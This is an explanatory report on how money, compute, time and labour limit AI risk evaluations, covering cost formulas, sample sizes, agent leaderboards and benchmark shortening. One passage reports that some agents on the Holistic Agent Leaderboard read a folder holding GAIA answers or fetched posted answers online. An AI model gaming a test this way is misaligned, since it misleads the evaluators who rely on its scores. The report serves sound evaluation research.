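# How time, money, computing power and human effort limit the testing of AI for risk

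## What an evaluation costs and what the spending buys

An AI risk evaluation is a planned test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or can be made to do, to help people judge whether it could cause serious harm. Evaluators look, for example, at whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, break into computer networks, or act on its own in ways that limit human oversight. The companies that build the most capable models run such tests. External evaluators, who do not work for the company that built the model, also run them. They include government bodies, nonprofit groups, specialist firms and academics. Test results inform decisions about releasing a model and the safeguards it needs.

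Every test of an AI system for risk uses money, computing power, calendar time and people's labour. An evaluator who runs short of one of these has to measure fewer things or measure them less well.

### From design to report

The AI Security Institute, the UK government's testing body, describes its procedure in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year of work. Design comes first and takes mostly expert labour. Specialists map the steps by which a model's help could lead to harm, then write tasks that represent those steps. A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule is called a benchmark. Many designs also need a human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same tasks, for comparison. Timing skilled people on the tasks also lets evaluators state a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take,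 that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

Next, the evaluator needs access to the model. External evaluators have to negotiate for it, and they are short of time when a release date is close. The Institute asks companies for a version of the model trained only to be helpful, the ability to switch safeguards off, and the means to train the model further.

Those requests serve the third step, elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Engineers try different prompts, give the model extra training, look for ways round its refusals, and build a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. A model that works through many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line is called an agent. Elicitation uses skilled staff time and a good deal of computing, and it has no natural end point. The Institute wrote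 that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to reach the limit of a model's abilities.

Evaluators then carry out the runs, each of which is one attempt by one agent at one task. Most pay for runs by the token, the unit of text a model reads or writes, and many set a token budget, which ends a run once the agent has used a set number of tokens. They can grade some tasks mechanically, for example by checking whether the agent found a string of text hidden in a target computer. Open-ended answers need either human experts or an automated judge, an AI model that grades another model's output. Experts still have to write the judge's marking scheme and compare its marks with their own. Finally, staff check the results for errors and write the report.

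An uplift trial compares people who get help from AI with people who do not, so its main expense is the participants' time. The Institute says such studies are too slow to cover every area of concern.

### Practicality

People who set language examinations have a word for the fit between a test and the means to run it. Lyle Bachman and Adrian Palmer, in their textbook *Language Testing in Practice* (1996), define practicality as a ratio:

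practicality = available resources ÷ required resources

If the ratio of available resources to required resources is one or more, the test can go ahead; otherwise, the tester must find more resources or change the test. Nguyen's *Evaluative commentary on a language test* lists the resources Bachman and Palmer had in mind: time, equipment, materials, space and people.

Bachman's chapter in Elder, Brown and colleagues' *Experimenting with uncertainty* (2001) says that a test's usefulness depends on the balance among six qualities, one of which is practicality. Of the other five, reliability and construct validity matter most here. A test is reliable if the same test taker would get about the same score on another day or from another marker. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion that people draw from it. The remaining three are authenticity (how closely the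 test tasks match tasks outside the test), interactiveness (how far a task engages the test taker's own abilities) and impact on people and institutions. Practicality differs from the other five because it depends on the tester's circumstances as well as on the test.

Saving resources can make a test more reliable but less valid. Nguyen reviewed an English examination at a Japanese junior college in which students read a passage about sea turtles and then chose whether the turtles are "dangerous", "endangered" or "danger". Teachers can mark that item in a second and will all mark it the same way. But a student can get it right by spotting the word in the passage, so the item is a poor test of reading comprehension. Cambridge English's *Principles of good practice* (2016) notes that longer tests can be more valid because they collect more data, but may be impractical to administer.

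*Key tips for teaching in the clinical setting*, a paper on medical education, reports a definition of an assessment's usefulness as the product of its reliability, validity, feasibility, cost-effectiveness and other qualities, so a zero for any one of them makes the usefulness zero. For risk testing, this seems a better model than Bachman's "balance", because a cheap and perfectly consistent test of the wrong thing is useless.

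### A formula for the cost

The required resources in Bachman and Palmer's ratio break down as follows for an AI evaluation:

execution cost = settings × tasks × repeats × (tokens per run × price per token + grading per run) + staff hours × hourly pay

total cost = development cost + the execution cost of every use

A "setting" is one model in one scaffold with one token budget. Agent benchmarks usually measure this combination rather than the model alone, as Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) points out.

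*CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on the finances of construction firms, ran 40 tasks five times each. The 200 runs used about 9.9 million input tokens and 0.3 million output tokens, which comes to less than $3 at the prices of openly available models. The same tokens would cost about $57, or 29 cents a run, at the list price of Claude Opus 4.8.

Input accounts for most of the cost because the scaffold sends the whole history back to the model at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a ten-step run processes 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 10,000 = 55,000 input tokens, while a hundred-step run processes just over five million, about ninety times as many. Providers' discounts for repeated text reduce the cost, but long tasks remain disproportionately expensive.

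*AutoformBench* (2026) is at the other end of the range. Its tasks require agents to write advanced mathematics in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Nine models attempted 341 tasks once each, at a total cost of $125,606, or about $41 a run. Unsuccessful runs accounted for 61.8% of the cost, averaging $57 against $28 for successful ones, presumably because an agent that is stuck keeps trying. Just over half the money was spent on the 125 tasks that at most one model solved. In tests for dangerous abilities, as in these mathematics tests, the tasks at the edge of what models can do are the most informative about a new model and also the most expensive to run.

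Grading an evaluation can cost more than running it. In PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce published machine-learning research, Hugging Face puts one attempt at about $400 and its grading at $66 with a cheap automated judge. With OpenAI's larger o1 model as judge, grading would cost about $830. Staff time is harder to find in published accounts. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of agent tests that involve physical systems, found that benchmarks report cost rarely or inconsistently. One exception, a test of software for small circuit boards, reported about 100 hours of human validation.

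The split between development and execution comes from *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026). Development covers methods, datasets and fitting the test into a company's systems. Execution covers the computing, time and human involvement of each use. A developer can spread the cost of development over many models, until the tasks become too easy to tell new models apart and the work has to be redone. Mougan and colleagues count both costs, together with the intrusion on the company's business, as the burden of an evaluation, a term that matters in European Union law. They weigh burden against informational value, which is how much we learn from the evaluation about the risk it is meant to assess. They ask that a test be realistic, sensitive to real changes in performance, specific to the risk, and rigorous. Realism mostly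 raises the tokens and staff hours in the formula. Rigour mostly raises the number of tasks and repeats, by an amount that can be estimated statistically.

### How many runs are enough

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger population of possible tasks. A score is then an estimate, and its standard error measures how far it would typically stray if someone drew a fresh sample. For tasks that an agent either passes or fails, with success rate p on n tasks:

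standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If an agent succeeds on 50% of 100 tasks, the standard error is √(0.25/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the result is 50% plus or minus about 10 points. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so halving the interval takes four times as many tasks, or 400. The formula is unreliable at extreme success rates. If an agent never fails, the formula gives a standard error of zero, and evaluators need a different bound, one also used in road testing of self-driving cars.

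Comparing two models takes more, because both scores are uncertain. Suppose an evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a real 5-point difference (statisticians call this 80% power) and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. Miller's formula for the number of tasks reduces to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/d²

where d is the difference and V is the variance of the gap between the two models' scores on a single task. For two models near 50% on separate sets of tasks, V is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and n comes to about 1,570 independent tasks for each model. At $20 a run that is about $31,000 per model. At the *AutoformBench* average it would be about $64,000.

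Giving both models the same tasks lowers the bill, because a task that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other and part of the variation cancels. Repeating each task lowers V as well, but every repeat is another run to pay for. The table applies Miller's formula to the same 5-point difference. It assumes that tasks range evenly from impossible to certain and that the two models' success rates across tasks have a correlation of 0.5. (Miller's own worked example uses 1/9 for the variance between tasks; these assumptions give 1/12, the value used here.)

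| Runs per task | Tasks needed | Runs per model | Cost per model at $20 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,310 | 1,310 | $26,000 |
| 2 | 790 | 1,570 | $31,000 |
| 4 | 520 | 2,090 | $42,000 |
| 10 | 370 | 3,660 | $73,000 |

New tasks therefore add more precision per run than repeats do, but someone has to write them. For a single comparison of two models, running each task twice instead of once reduces the number of tasks needed by 520 and adds about 520 runs across both models, so it saves money if a task costs more than $20 to write. Tasks that need a virologist or a security engineer cost far more than that. Evaluators in these fields have good reason to use only a few dozen tasks, repeat them, and accept wide intervals.

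All of this assumes independent tasks, but many benchmarks contain groups of related ones. Miller measured the effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, making the test about as precise as one with 1,000 unrelated questions. Published comparisons often ignore such limits. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) examined seven agent benchmarks and compared each agent with the next one that was both more expensive and more accurate. In 27 of 35 comparisons, the data could not establish that the extra accuracy was real.

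### Noise and bias

The errors described so far are random noise, which shrinks with more data. Repeating each task reduces only the part that comes from the agent performing differently on the same task. Under the assumptions in the table, running each of 100 tasks four times instead of once narrows the interval from about 10 points either way to 7. No number of repeats gets it below about 6, because the remaining error comes from which tasks the evaluator happened to choose.

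Bias is an error that goes in the same direction every time. Suppose an agent would solve 50% of a set of tasks if it could work for as long as it needed, but solves only 30% under a small token budget. An evaluator who runs 100 tasks under that budget would report 30%, give or take 9 points, and one who runs 10,000 would report 30%, give or take 0.9 points. Spending a hundred times as much narrows the margin of error but leaves the estimate 20 points too low.

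Most ways of saving resources in a risk evaluation bias the result downwards. A small token budget, a crude scaffold, a few days of elicitation instead of a few weeks, or safeguards that testers had no time to get round all tend to hide abilities that a determined user could bring out. The result is a false negative, meaning the test misses a dangerous ability or behaviour that the system has. Scores can also come out too high. The AI Security Institute warns that this happens when engineers tune a model on the same tasks they later use to test it, so it keeps the two sets apart. That precaution costs little, whereas correcting the downward bias means paying for longer runs and more skilled labour.

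An evaluator also cannot count on the bias to cancel when comparing models. In *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research tasks, the leading agent changes with the amount each agent may spend per run. With 48 tasks and one run per task, noise may account for some of those changes, but a ranking at one budget is weak evidence about the ranking at another.

Evaluators usually cope with limited resources by testing in stages. The Institute described a light tier of automated tests that takes a few days, a standard tier of one to two weeks with manual elicitation, and an elevated tier of several weeks that can include uplift trials. Worrying results in one tier trigger the next. Mougan and colleagues recommend a similar order, reasoning that a model that clearly fails simplified tasks is unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Their example is HonestCyberEval, which makes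 the task easier by showing the model the code segments that contain a security flaw.

The Institute was less sure that a low tier can stand in for a higher one, and it listed false negatives among the open questions. The likely direction of error depends on why a test is cheap. HonestCyberEval is cheap because its task is easier than real life, so its errors tend to be false alarms, which a later stage can correct. When a test is cheap because the evaluators spent little on elicitation or stopped the agent early, its errors tend towards false reassurance. A staged scheme stops testing after a reassuring result, so no later stage would correct those errors.

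## The price of testing agents: the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project led by researchers at Princeton University, is one of the most complete public records of what it costs to test agents. Its benchmarks measure ordinary abilities, such as fixing software, searching the web and changing airline bookings. Evaluators who look for dangerous abilities run the same kinds of agents and pay the same prices per token, so HAL's costs are a reasonable guide to theirs.

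*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) addresses several problems with testing agents. Setting up a single benchmark could take one person a week, and scores from different teams were hard to compare because each team used its own software. Few teams reported costs, and because few read the agents' logs, most could miss an agent that had looked up the answers online.

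HAL's software runs any agent on any of nine benchmarks and records every call to a model along with its price. It spreads the runs over hundreds of rented machines, which cut the time for a benchmark from weeks to hours. The team tested different models in the same scaffold on each benchmark, and on some it added a second scaffold for comparison. Testing nine models on nine benchmarks took 21,730 runs and cost about $40,000, or $1.84 a run. That sum covers computing but not the labour of the paper's 31 authors.

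### Where the money goes

Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, added up the cost of HAL's tests after the team had run more of them. The total was about $46,000 for 242 passes, where a pass means one agent attempting every task in a benchmark. Hugging Face calls this an independent reproduction of HAL's figure, but Ndzomga is a member of the HAL team and used HAL's own records. The average pass cost $190, but the cost varied enormously from pass to pass. In the table, the medians and maximums come from Ndzomga and the minimums from Hugging Face.

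| Benchmark | Tasks in one pass | Cheapest pass | Median pass | Most expensive pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 165 questions that need web search and reasoning | $7.80 | $140 | $2,829 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 errands on websites | $5 | $276 | $1,610 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 faults in real software | $4 | $163 | $1,600 |
| SciCode | 65 scientific programming problems | $0.12 | $67 | $625 |
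| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 research papers to reproduce from their code | $2 | $66 | $510 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 customer-service requests | $0.31 | $22 | $180 |

The most expensive GAIA pass cost $2,829 before any discount for repeated text, more than 20,000 times as much as the cheapest SciCode pass. The agent was OpenAI's o3 model in the general-purpose scaffold of Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), and Hugging Face gives its score as 28.5%. On HAL's public website, the top GAIA agent is Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same scaffold, with a score of 74.5% for $178.

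Costs vary this much because the effects of three choices multiply. The model determines the price per token. The scaffold largely determines how much text the model reads at each step and how many steps it takes. The token budget and the amount of reasoning the evaluator requests limit how long the agent can run.

HAL's most expensive model, Claude Opus 4.1, cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. Its cheapest, Gemini 2.0 Flash, cost $0.10 and $0.40. If a scaffold makes an agent read an extra 200,000 tokens per task, that adds 2 cents a task with Gemini, or $3.30 over the 165 GAIA questions, and $3 a task with Opus, or $495 over the same questions.

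The effect of reasoning effort is clearest when the model and scaffold stay the same. On USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 53.1% at its low reasoning setting for $25 and 64.8% at its high setting for $77. But in 21 of the 36 comparisons that Kapoor and colleagues made, more reasoning left accuracy the same or lowered it.

Scaffolds can matter even more than reasoning effort. A $22,000 test of agent configurations by a project called Exgentic, cited by Hugging Face, found a 33-fold spread in cost on identical tasks. HAL's best-known example comes from Online Mind2Web, where a scaffold called Browser-Use with Claude Sonnet 4 completed 40% of tasks for $1,577, while one called SeeAct with GPT-5 completed 42% for $171. Kapoor and colleagues present this as an effect of scaffolds, but the two agents also use different models, so the comparison doesn't show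 how much of the ninefold difference in cost comes from each. The two-point difference in accuracy is well within the margin of error, which is roughly eight points either way with 300 tasks and one run per task, or somewhat less because both agents attempted the same tasks.

The best scaffold depends on the model, so evaluators cannot get round this by finding one and using it for everything. On Online Mind2Web, Claude models did better with Browser-Use, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. A fair comparison therefore needs several scaffolds for each model. Nine models on nine benchmarks make 81 combinations. Testing each with two scaffolds and two levels of reasoning would take 324 passes and cost about $62,000 at $190 a pass. Kapoor and colleagues reported on 142 combinations. They left out Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000, half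 as much as everything else combined.

### Accuracy against cost

HAL plots each agent's accuracy against its cost and marks the Pareto frontier, the line through the agents that give the best accuracy for a given budget. Claude Opus 4.1 reached the frontier on only one of the eight benchmarks it was tested on. Gemini 2.0 Flash reached it on seven of nine, usually because it was very cheap.

The charts of accuracy against cost go out of date as prices change. OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% after its release, which moved every o3 agent on the chart even though the agents had not changed. Kapoor and colleagues therefore also plot accuracy against the number of tokens used, and on that measure Opus 4.1 is on the frontier for three benchmarks instead of one.

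A risk evaluator cannot ignore an expensive model that is only slightly better, as someone choosing an agent for office work can, because a person intent on harm may be willing to pay for it. The most expensive agent in Ndzomga's figures for SWE-bench Verified Mini cost $32 a task, which is a lot for a routine software fix but very little for a break-in. The cost of a dangerous success is useful to the evaluator mainly because it indicates how many people could afford one.

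### One run or eight

Kapoor and colleagues ran most agents only once per task, citing cost. A single run cannot show whether an agent that solved a task would solve it again.

Hugging Face reports, at second hand, that success on the customer-service benchmark HAL also uses can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when an agent has to succeed on all eight runs. If the agent had the same 60% chance on every task, it would succeed eight times in a row on only 0.6⁸ = 1.7% of tasks. If it always solved some tasks and never solved the rest, the figure would stay at 60%. A result of 25% means that the agent was dependable on some tasks and erratic on many others, which the single-run score does not show.

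An airline that lets an agent change bookings needs it to succeed every time, but the risk from an attacker who can try again depends on the chance of at least one success. If an agent has a 10% chance of breaking into a particular system on each attempt, an evaluator who runs the task once will see a failure nine times out of ten. Eight runs would reveal the ability with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. Single runs can therefore produce false negatives even when the elicitation is good.

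Hugging Face estimates that a statistically credible version of HAL would cost about $320,000, eight times the original $40,000. Nobody has run such a test, and the estimate assumes that every agent would run every task eight times at the original prices. An evaluator who wanted only to know how much the agents' results vary between runs could repeat a sample of the tasks for much less.

Repeats would also leave a large source of error almost untouched. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, reanalysed HAL's records along with those of a second collection of benchmarks. They measured how reliably a benchmark ranks models, on a scale from 0 to 1:

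reliability = M / (M + A/t + B/s + R/(t × s))

Here M is the variance due to lasting differences between models, A is the variance due to some models suiting particular tasks, and B is the variance due to some models suiting particular scaffolds. R is the unexplained remainder, t is the number of tasks and s is the number of scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks A/t and the remainder but doesn't change B/s. If B is as large as M and the evaluator uses two scaffolds, reliability cannot rise above 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67, however many tasks the evaluator adds. Repeating runs helps even less, because it reduces only part of R.

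Benchmarks rank complete agents, meaning a model in a particular scaffold, with a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, but they rank the underlying models with a reliability of 0.15 to 0.84. HAL has two or three scaffolds per benchmark, and Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise reliability by less than 0.1. The lower reliability for models is awkward for risk evaluation, because a company usually has to decide whether to release a model, and its users can then build their own scaffolds.

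Hardy and colleagues recommend spreading the budget across more benchmarks. Dividing the same number of tasks among nine benchmarks, instead of taking them all from one, raises the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. Their calculation assumes that extra benchmarks cost nothing to set up. It also applies to rankings of general ability. An evaluator assessing one particular hazard cannot make up for a limited test of it by adding eight benchmarks that measure other things.

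### Why HAL stopped adding models

By April 2026 HAL had grown to 26,597 runs. The total was the same in November, and all the agents at the top of its tables still used models from 2025. The Princeton group had stopped adding new models so it could work on measuring reliability. Hugging Face connects the pause with the cost of reducing noise, but the group itself gives only the reliability work as its reason.

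Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report the first results of that work in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and ran every task five times. With 165 GAIA questions and 26 customer-service tasks, these tests alone took 14,325 runs, more than half as many as the whole leaderboard contains for nine benchmarks. The team also reworded each task in five ways, made the agents' tools fail at random, and changed the format of the data.

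Their measure of consistency for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that solves a task in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that solves it half the time scores 0. An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, so a high score shows that an agent is predictable but not that it is good.

Over two years of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only a little, and hardly at all on GAIA. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. The 15 agents range from 17% to 80% in accuracy but only from 0.69 to 0.87 in overall reliability.

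The same work found errors that repeating the tests would not have removed. HAL's general-purpose scaffold gave agents access to a folder that contained the GAIA answers, and some agents went straight to websites where the answers were posted. The top three GAIA agents on the leaderboard all use that scaffold, so their scores may be too high. Missing software also made agents fail every task that involved a spreadsheet, which would have lowered scores. On the customer-service benchmark, earlier researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. HAL had already spent about $1,000 testing agents on that benchmark with a scaffold whose worked examples came from the test itself, and had to discard the results.

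Grading was another source of error. After checking by hand, the Princeton group raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench Hard from 77.8% to 95.5%, or eight more of the 45 tasks, and declared the benchmark solved. Errors this large suggest that an evaluator with a little money left should read the logs before paying for more runs.

### Tests that include long computing jobs

Some benchmarks require the agent to train AI models or run other long experiments, so the evaluator must rent specialised processors as well as pay for tokens. These benchmarks matter for risk because they measure whether AI systems could carry out AI research on their own. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) warn that such systems might speed up development faster than people can understand and check the results.

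PaperBench, which OpenAI built, asks an agent to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The agent writes the code, a fresh computer runs it, and an automated judge checks the outcome against a marking scheme. The 20 schemes contain 8,316 separate criteria, and each took several weeks to write with the help of one of the paper's authors. For OpenAI's o1 model working for up to 12 hours on each paper, the costs are:

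- attempts: 20 × $400 = $8,000
- grading: 20 × $66 = $1,320
- total: $9,320, plus the rent of the processors

Starace and colleagues made three attempts at each paper in their main experiment. At these prices, that would cost about $28,000 per model.

PaperBench also has a cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, in which nobody runs the code. PaperBench estimates that attempts would take half as long, cutting their cost to $4,000. Grading falls to $10 a paper, for a total of about $4,200. The judge still reads the code and decides whether it looks correct, but no longer checks whether the program works or whether the results match those in the original paper.

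That omission raised o1's score from 24.4% on the full version to 43.4% on Code-Dev. Its scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48, so the Code-Dev score accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the full score (0.48² = 0.23). Code-Dev is an easier test, so mistaking its result for the full one would overstate what a model can do. Starace and colleagues describe it as a noisy preliminary indication.

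*What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) reduces the test further. It uses only a small selection of Code-Dev papers and stops the standard agents after one hour, on the grounds that agents in the original study gained little after that. This was true of o1, but a later model might make good use of the remaining eleven hours.

PaperBench also shows that the scaffold can change which model scores higher. With a simple scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0% and o1 scored 13.2%. With one that prevented agents from finishing early, o1 scored 24.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 16.1%. Evaluators who could afford to test only one scaffold would have reported one of these rankings without knowing that the other scaffold reversed it.

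MLE-bench, also from OpenAI, gives an agent 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. Each attempt lasts 24 hours on one processor, so one pass through all 75 takes 1,800 processor-hours. Hugging Face prices these hours at $1.50 each, which comes to $2,700, and estimates a total of about $5,500 with the tokens for OpenAI's o1-preview. At that price, three passes for each of six models would cost about $99,000.

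RE-Bench comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, and has seven research engineering tasks. Each lasts up to eight hours and needs between one and six high-end processors. Running all seven once therefore takes between 56 and 336 processor-hours, or $140 to $840 at Hugging Face's price of $2.50 an hour, not counting tokens. The human baseline probably cost more, because it required 71 attempts by experts, which at eight hours each would be 568 hours of skilled work.

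### Who can afford to test

Hugging Face argues that money now limits independent testing of leading agents by academic groups, government AI safety institutes and journalists before technical skill does. It cites prices as evidence but gives no example of a group that had to give up.

HAL and the UK's AI Security Institute are both partial counterexamples. A university-led team produced HAL, and the institute, as Hugging Face itself mentions, has run agents for millions of steps to study the effect of extra computing power. A government body with those resources can afford a PaperBench pass, which costs about $9,300.

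So far, high prices seem to have kept outsiders from testing thoroughly more than from testing at all. HAL's team had grants from several foundations but still settled for single runs, used a 50-task version of a 500-task software benchmark, and did not test Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web. It also accepted free use of models from OpenAI and Google, whose products it ranks. A team without such support would have to cut more.

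AI companies' limits on the use of their models also hinder testing. Anthropic's standard spending limit was $5,000 a month even for its largest ordinary customers, so HAL needed special permission for bigger tests. Limits on how fast customers could send requests stopped even OpenAI's researchers from completing PaperBench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Falling token prices make existing tests cheaper to run. On CORE-Bench Hard, Claude Opus 4.1 in the benchmark's own scaffold scored 51.1% for $412, and the later Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold scored 77.8% for $87. But once a benchmark is solved, evaluators have to replace it with harder tasks and longer runs. Cheaper tokens also don't reduce the 1,800 processor-hours in MLE-bench or the weeks of expert work behind each PaperBench marking scheme.

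### Sharing the records

Testers can also save money by not paying for the same test twice. Hugging Face points out that a company, a university and an auditor may each test the same model on the same benchmark, and most of them publish only a final score. The next team cannot learn much from a score without knowing the scaffold, the settings and what the agent did on each task.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) offers a common format for results and a public collection of them. By May 2026 the collection held more than 200,000 results covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Batzner and colleagues estimate that reproducing those results would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and they call this conservative because it leaves out the extra expense of agents and repeated runs.

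HAL shows that detailed records are worth sharing. The team published the full logs of its runs, and Ndzomga, and separately Hardy and colleagues, drew new findings from HAL's results without paying to run the agents again. Hugging Face claims that using each expensive result twice would save more than every method of shortening benchmarks combined. That seems too strong, because using each result twice halves the bill, and shortened agent benchmarks already save about as much.

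Most of the shared collection is less detailed than HAL's logs. The Every Eval Ever format makes full records of individual tasks optional, and basic settings are often missing. On average across the 31 formats that feed the collection, 23% of results state the limit on the model's output. Such gaps can make results impossible to compare. For example, LLaMA 65B has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same test because different software ran it.

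Publishing logs can also compromise the benchmark, because a model trained on them may have learned the answers. HAL encrypts its logs to make them harder to collect automatically. Evaluators of dangerous abilities have another reason to be cautious, because a full record of a successful attack could help someone repeat it. Even with shared logs, somebody still has to pay for the first test of each new model, which is the test that matters when deciding whether to release it.

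## Making a test shorter: from HELM to adaptive testing

The obvious way to make the first test of a new model cheaper is to ask fewer questions. Researchers have mainly tried this on benchmarks of separate short questions, which have thousands of items to cut. This research has grown quickly since 2024, and *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on it. The methods are good at ranking models that resemble earlier ones, but much worse at showing whether a new model is dangerous.

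### HELM and Flash-HELM

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which Stanford University released in 2022, was an early sign that testing could become expensive. It covered 30 models and 42 scenarios, each a type of task, such as answering questions or summarising text, with its own data. Hugging Face puts the total cost at roughly $100,000. Testing one commercial model cost between $85 and $10,926, and testing one openly available model took between 540 and 4,200 hours on specialised processors.

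In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) investigated how much of this work affected the ranking. They took HELM's results for 37 models on its 16 core scenarios, about 65,000 questions, and repeatedly drew random subsets of the questions to see how often models changed places. A tenth of the questions gave nearly the same ranking. Using one question in every 400 still sorted the models into the same small groups.

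Perlitz and colleagues advise against removing whole scenarios, which did much more damage than removing questions. They also found that HELM could not separate some models even with all its questions, and neighbours in the ranking often swapped places. Removing a weaker model, Cohere Medium, from the comparison made the top two swap, because HELM scored each model by how often it beat the others.

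The best-known saving, of 100 to 200 times, comes from Flash-HELM, a procedure that Perlitz and colleagues built on these findings. The tester spends little on weak models, whose exact rank hardly matters, and more on strong ones. A new model goes through up to five stages:

| Stage | Questions per scenario | Possible error in rank | Stop if the best plausible rank is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4 places | 20th or lower |
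| 2 | 50 | 3 places | 10th or lower |
| 3 | 200 | 2 places | 5th or lower |
| 4 | 1,000 | 1 place | 2nd or lower |
| 5 | all | as small as HELM allows | (end of test) |

Suppose a model comes 22nd in the first stage. Its true rank could be four places higher, at 18th, so the tester moves on to 50 questions per scenario. If the model now comes 17th, give or take three places, its best plausible rank is 14th and the test stops after about 800 of the 65,000 questions.

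Perlitz and colleagues tried this on seven models that HELM added later. The ranks were within the intended margins, and the testing took up to 200 times less computing. But the savings are that large only for models that drop out in the first stage. A contender for first place has to take the full test, and the models that most need a risk evaluation are usually near the top.

### Item response theory

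Flash-HELM treats the questions in a scenario as interchangeable. In fact some questions separate strong models from weak ones far better than others do. Item response theory, which examiners use for tests such as the American SAT, describes these differences with a formula:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P(correct) is the probability that a model answers a question correctly, and exp is the exponential function. The model's ability, θ (theta), and the question's difficulty, b, are on the same scale, and a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The question's discrimination, a, determines how steeply that chance rises as ability increases. Researchers estimate a and b from the answers of many earlier models.

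Here are three invented questions and two levels of ability:

| Question | a | b | Chance of success at θ = 0 | Chance of success at θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | −2 | 88% | 95% |
| Medium | 2 | 0 | 50% | 88% |
| Hard | 1 | 2 | 12% | 27% |

To score a new model, the tester finds the ability that makes the model's answers most likely. A model that misses only the hard question has an estimated ability of about 1, while one that misses only the medium question has an estimated ability of 0. Both answer two of the three questions correctly, but the medium question counts for more because it has the highest discrimination.

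### Estimating a score on 14,000 questions from 100

Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, used item response theory to shorten several well-known benchmarks. One was MMLU, a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions on 57 subjects. They had the answers of 395 models, used three quarters of the models to build the short test, and kept the rest to check it. The method has four steps:

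1. Fit a version of the formula with several kinds of ability to the earlier models' answers.
2. Sort the questions into 100 groups with similar difficulty and similar demands, and choose the most typical question from each group.
3. Give the new model those 100 questions. Weight each answer by the size of its group, so a question that stands for 280 of the 14,000 counts for 2% of the score.
4. Estimate the model's abilities from the same answers, use the formula to predict its results on the other 13,900 questions, and average this prediction with the weighted score from step 3.

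For example, suppose a model gets 70 of the 100 questions right, and the formula predicts that it would get 66% of the other 13,900 right. The predicted score for the whole benchmark is (70 + 0.66 × 13,900)/14,000, or 66%. If the weighted score from step 3 is 70% and the two estimates get equal weight, the final estimate is 68%. In practice, the weights depend on how accurate the formula has been on earlier models and how many questions the new model has answered.

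The estimates were off by about 2 percentage points on average, and by no more than about 4 for every model except one very weak one. With 100 random questions and no formula, the average error for a model that scores near 50% would be about 4 points, and cutting it to 2 points would take about 400 questions.

The estimates stayed accurate when Polo and colleagues fitted the formula to older models and tested it on the newest quarter of the models. They expected larger errors if a model failed simple questions but answered hard ones, or if models improved rapidly. They recommended updating the selected questions regularly.

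### Adaptive testing

A fixed selection of 100 questions still includes some that are far too easy or too hard for a particular model. In adaptive testing, a computer chooses each question using the answers so far. It picks the one with the most Fisher information, which measures how much an answer would narrow the estimate of ability:

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

In the three-question example, a test that starts from an ability of 0 begins with the medium question because its information is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, compared with 0.10 for each of the others. If the model answers correctly and its estimated ability rises to 1, the hard question comes next because its information is now 0.20, compared with 0.05 for the easy one. If the model answers incorrectly, the easy question comes next.

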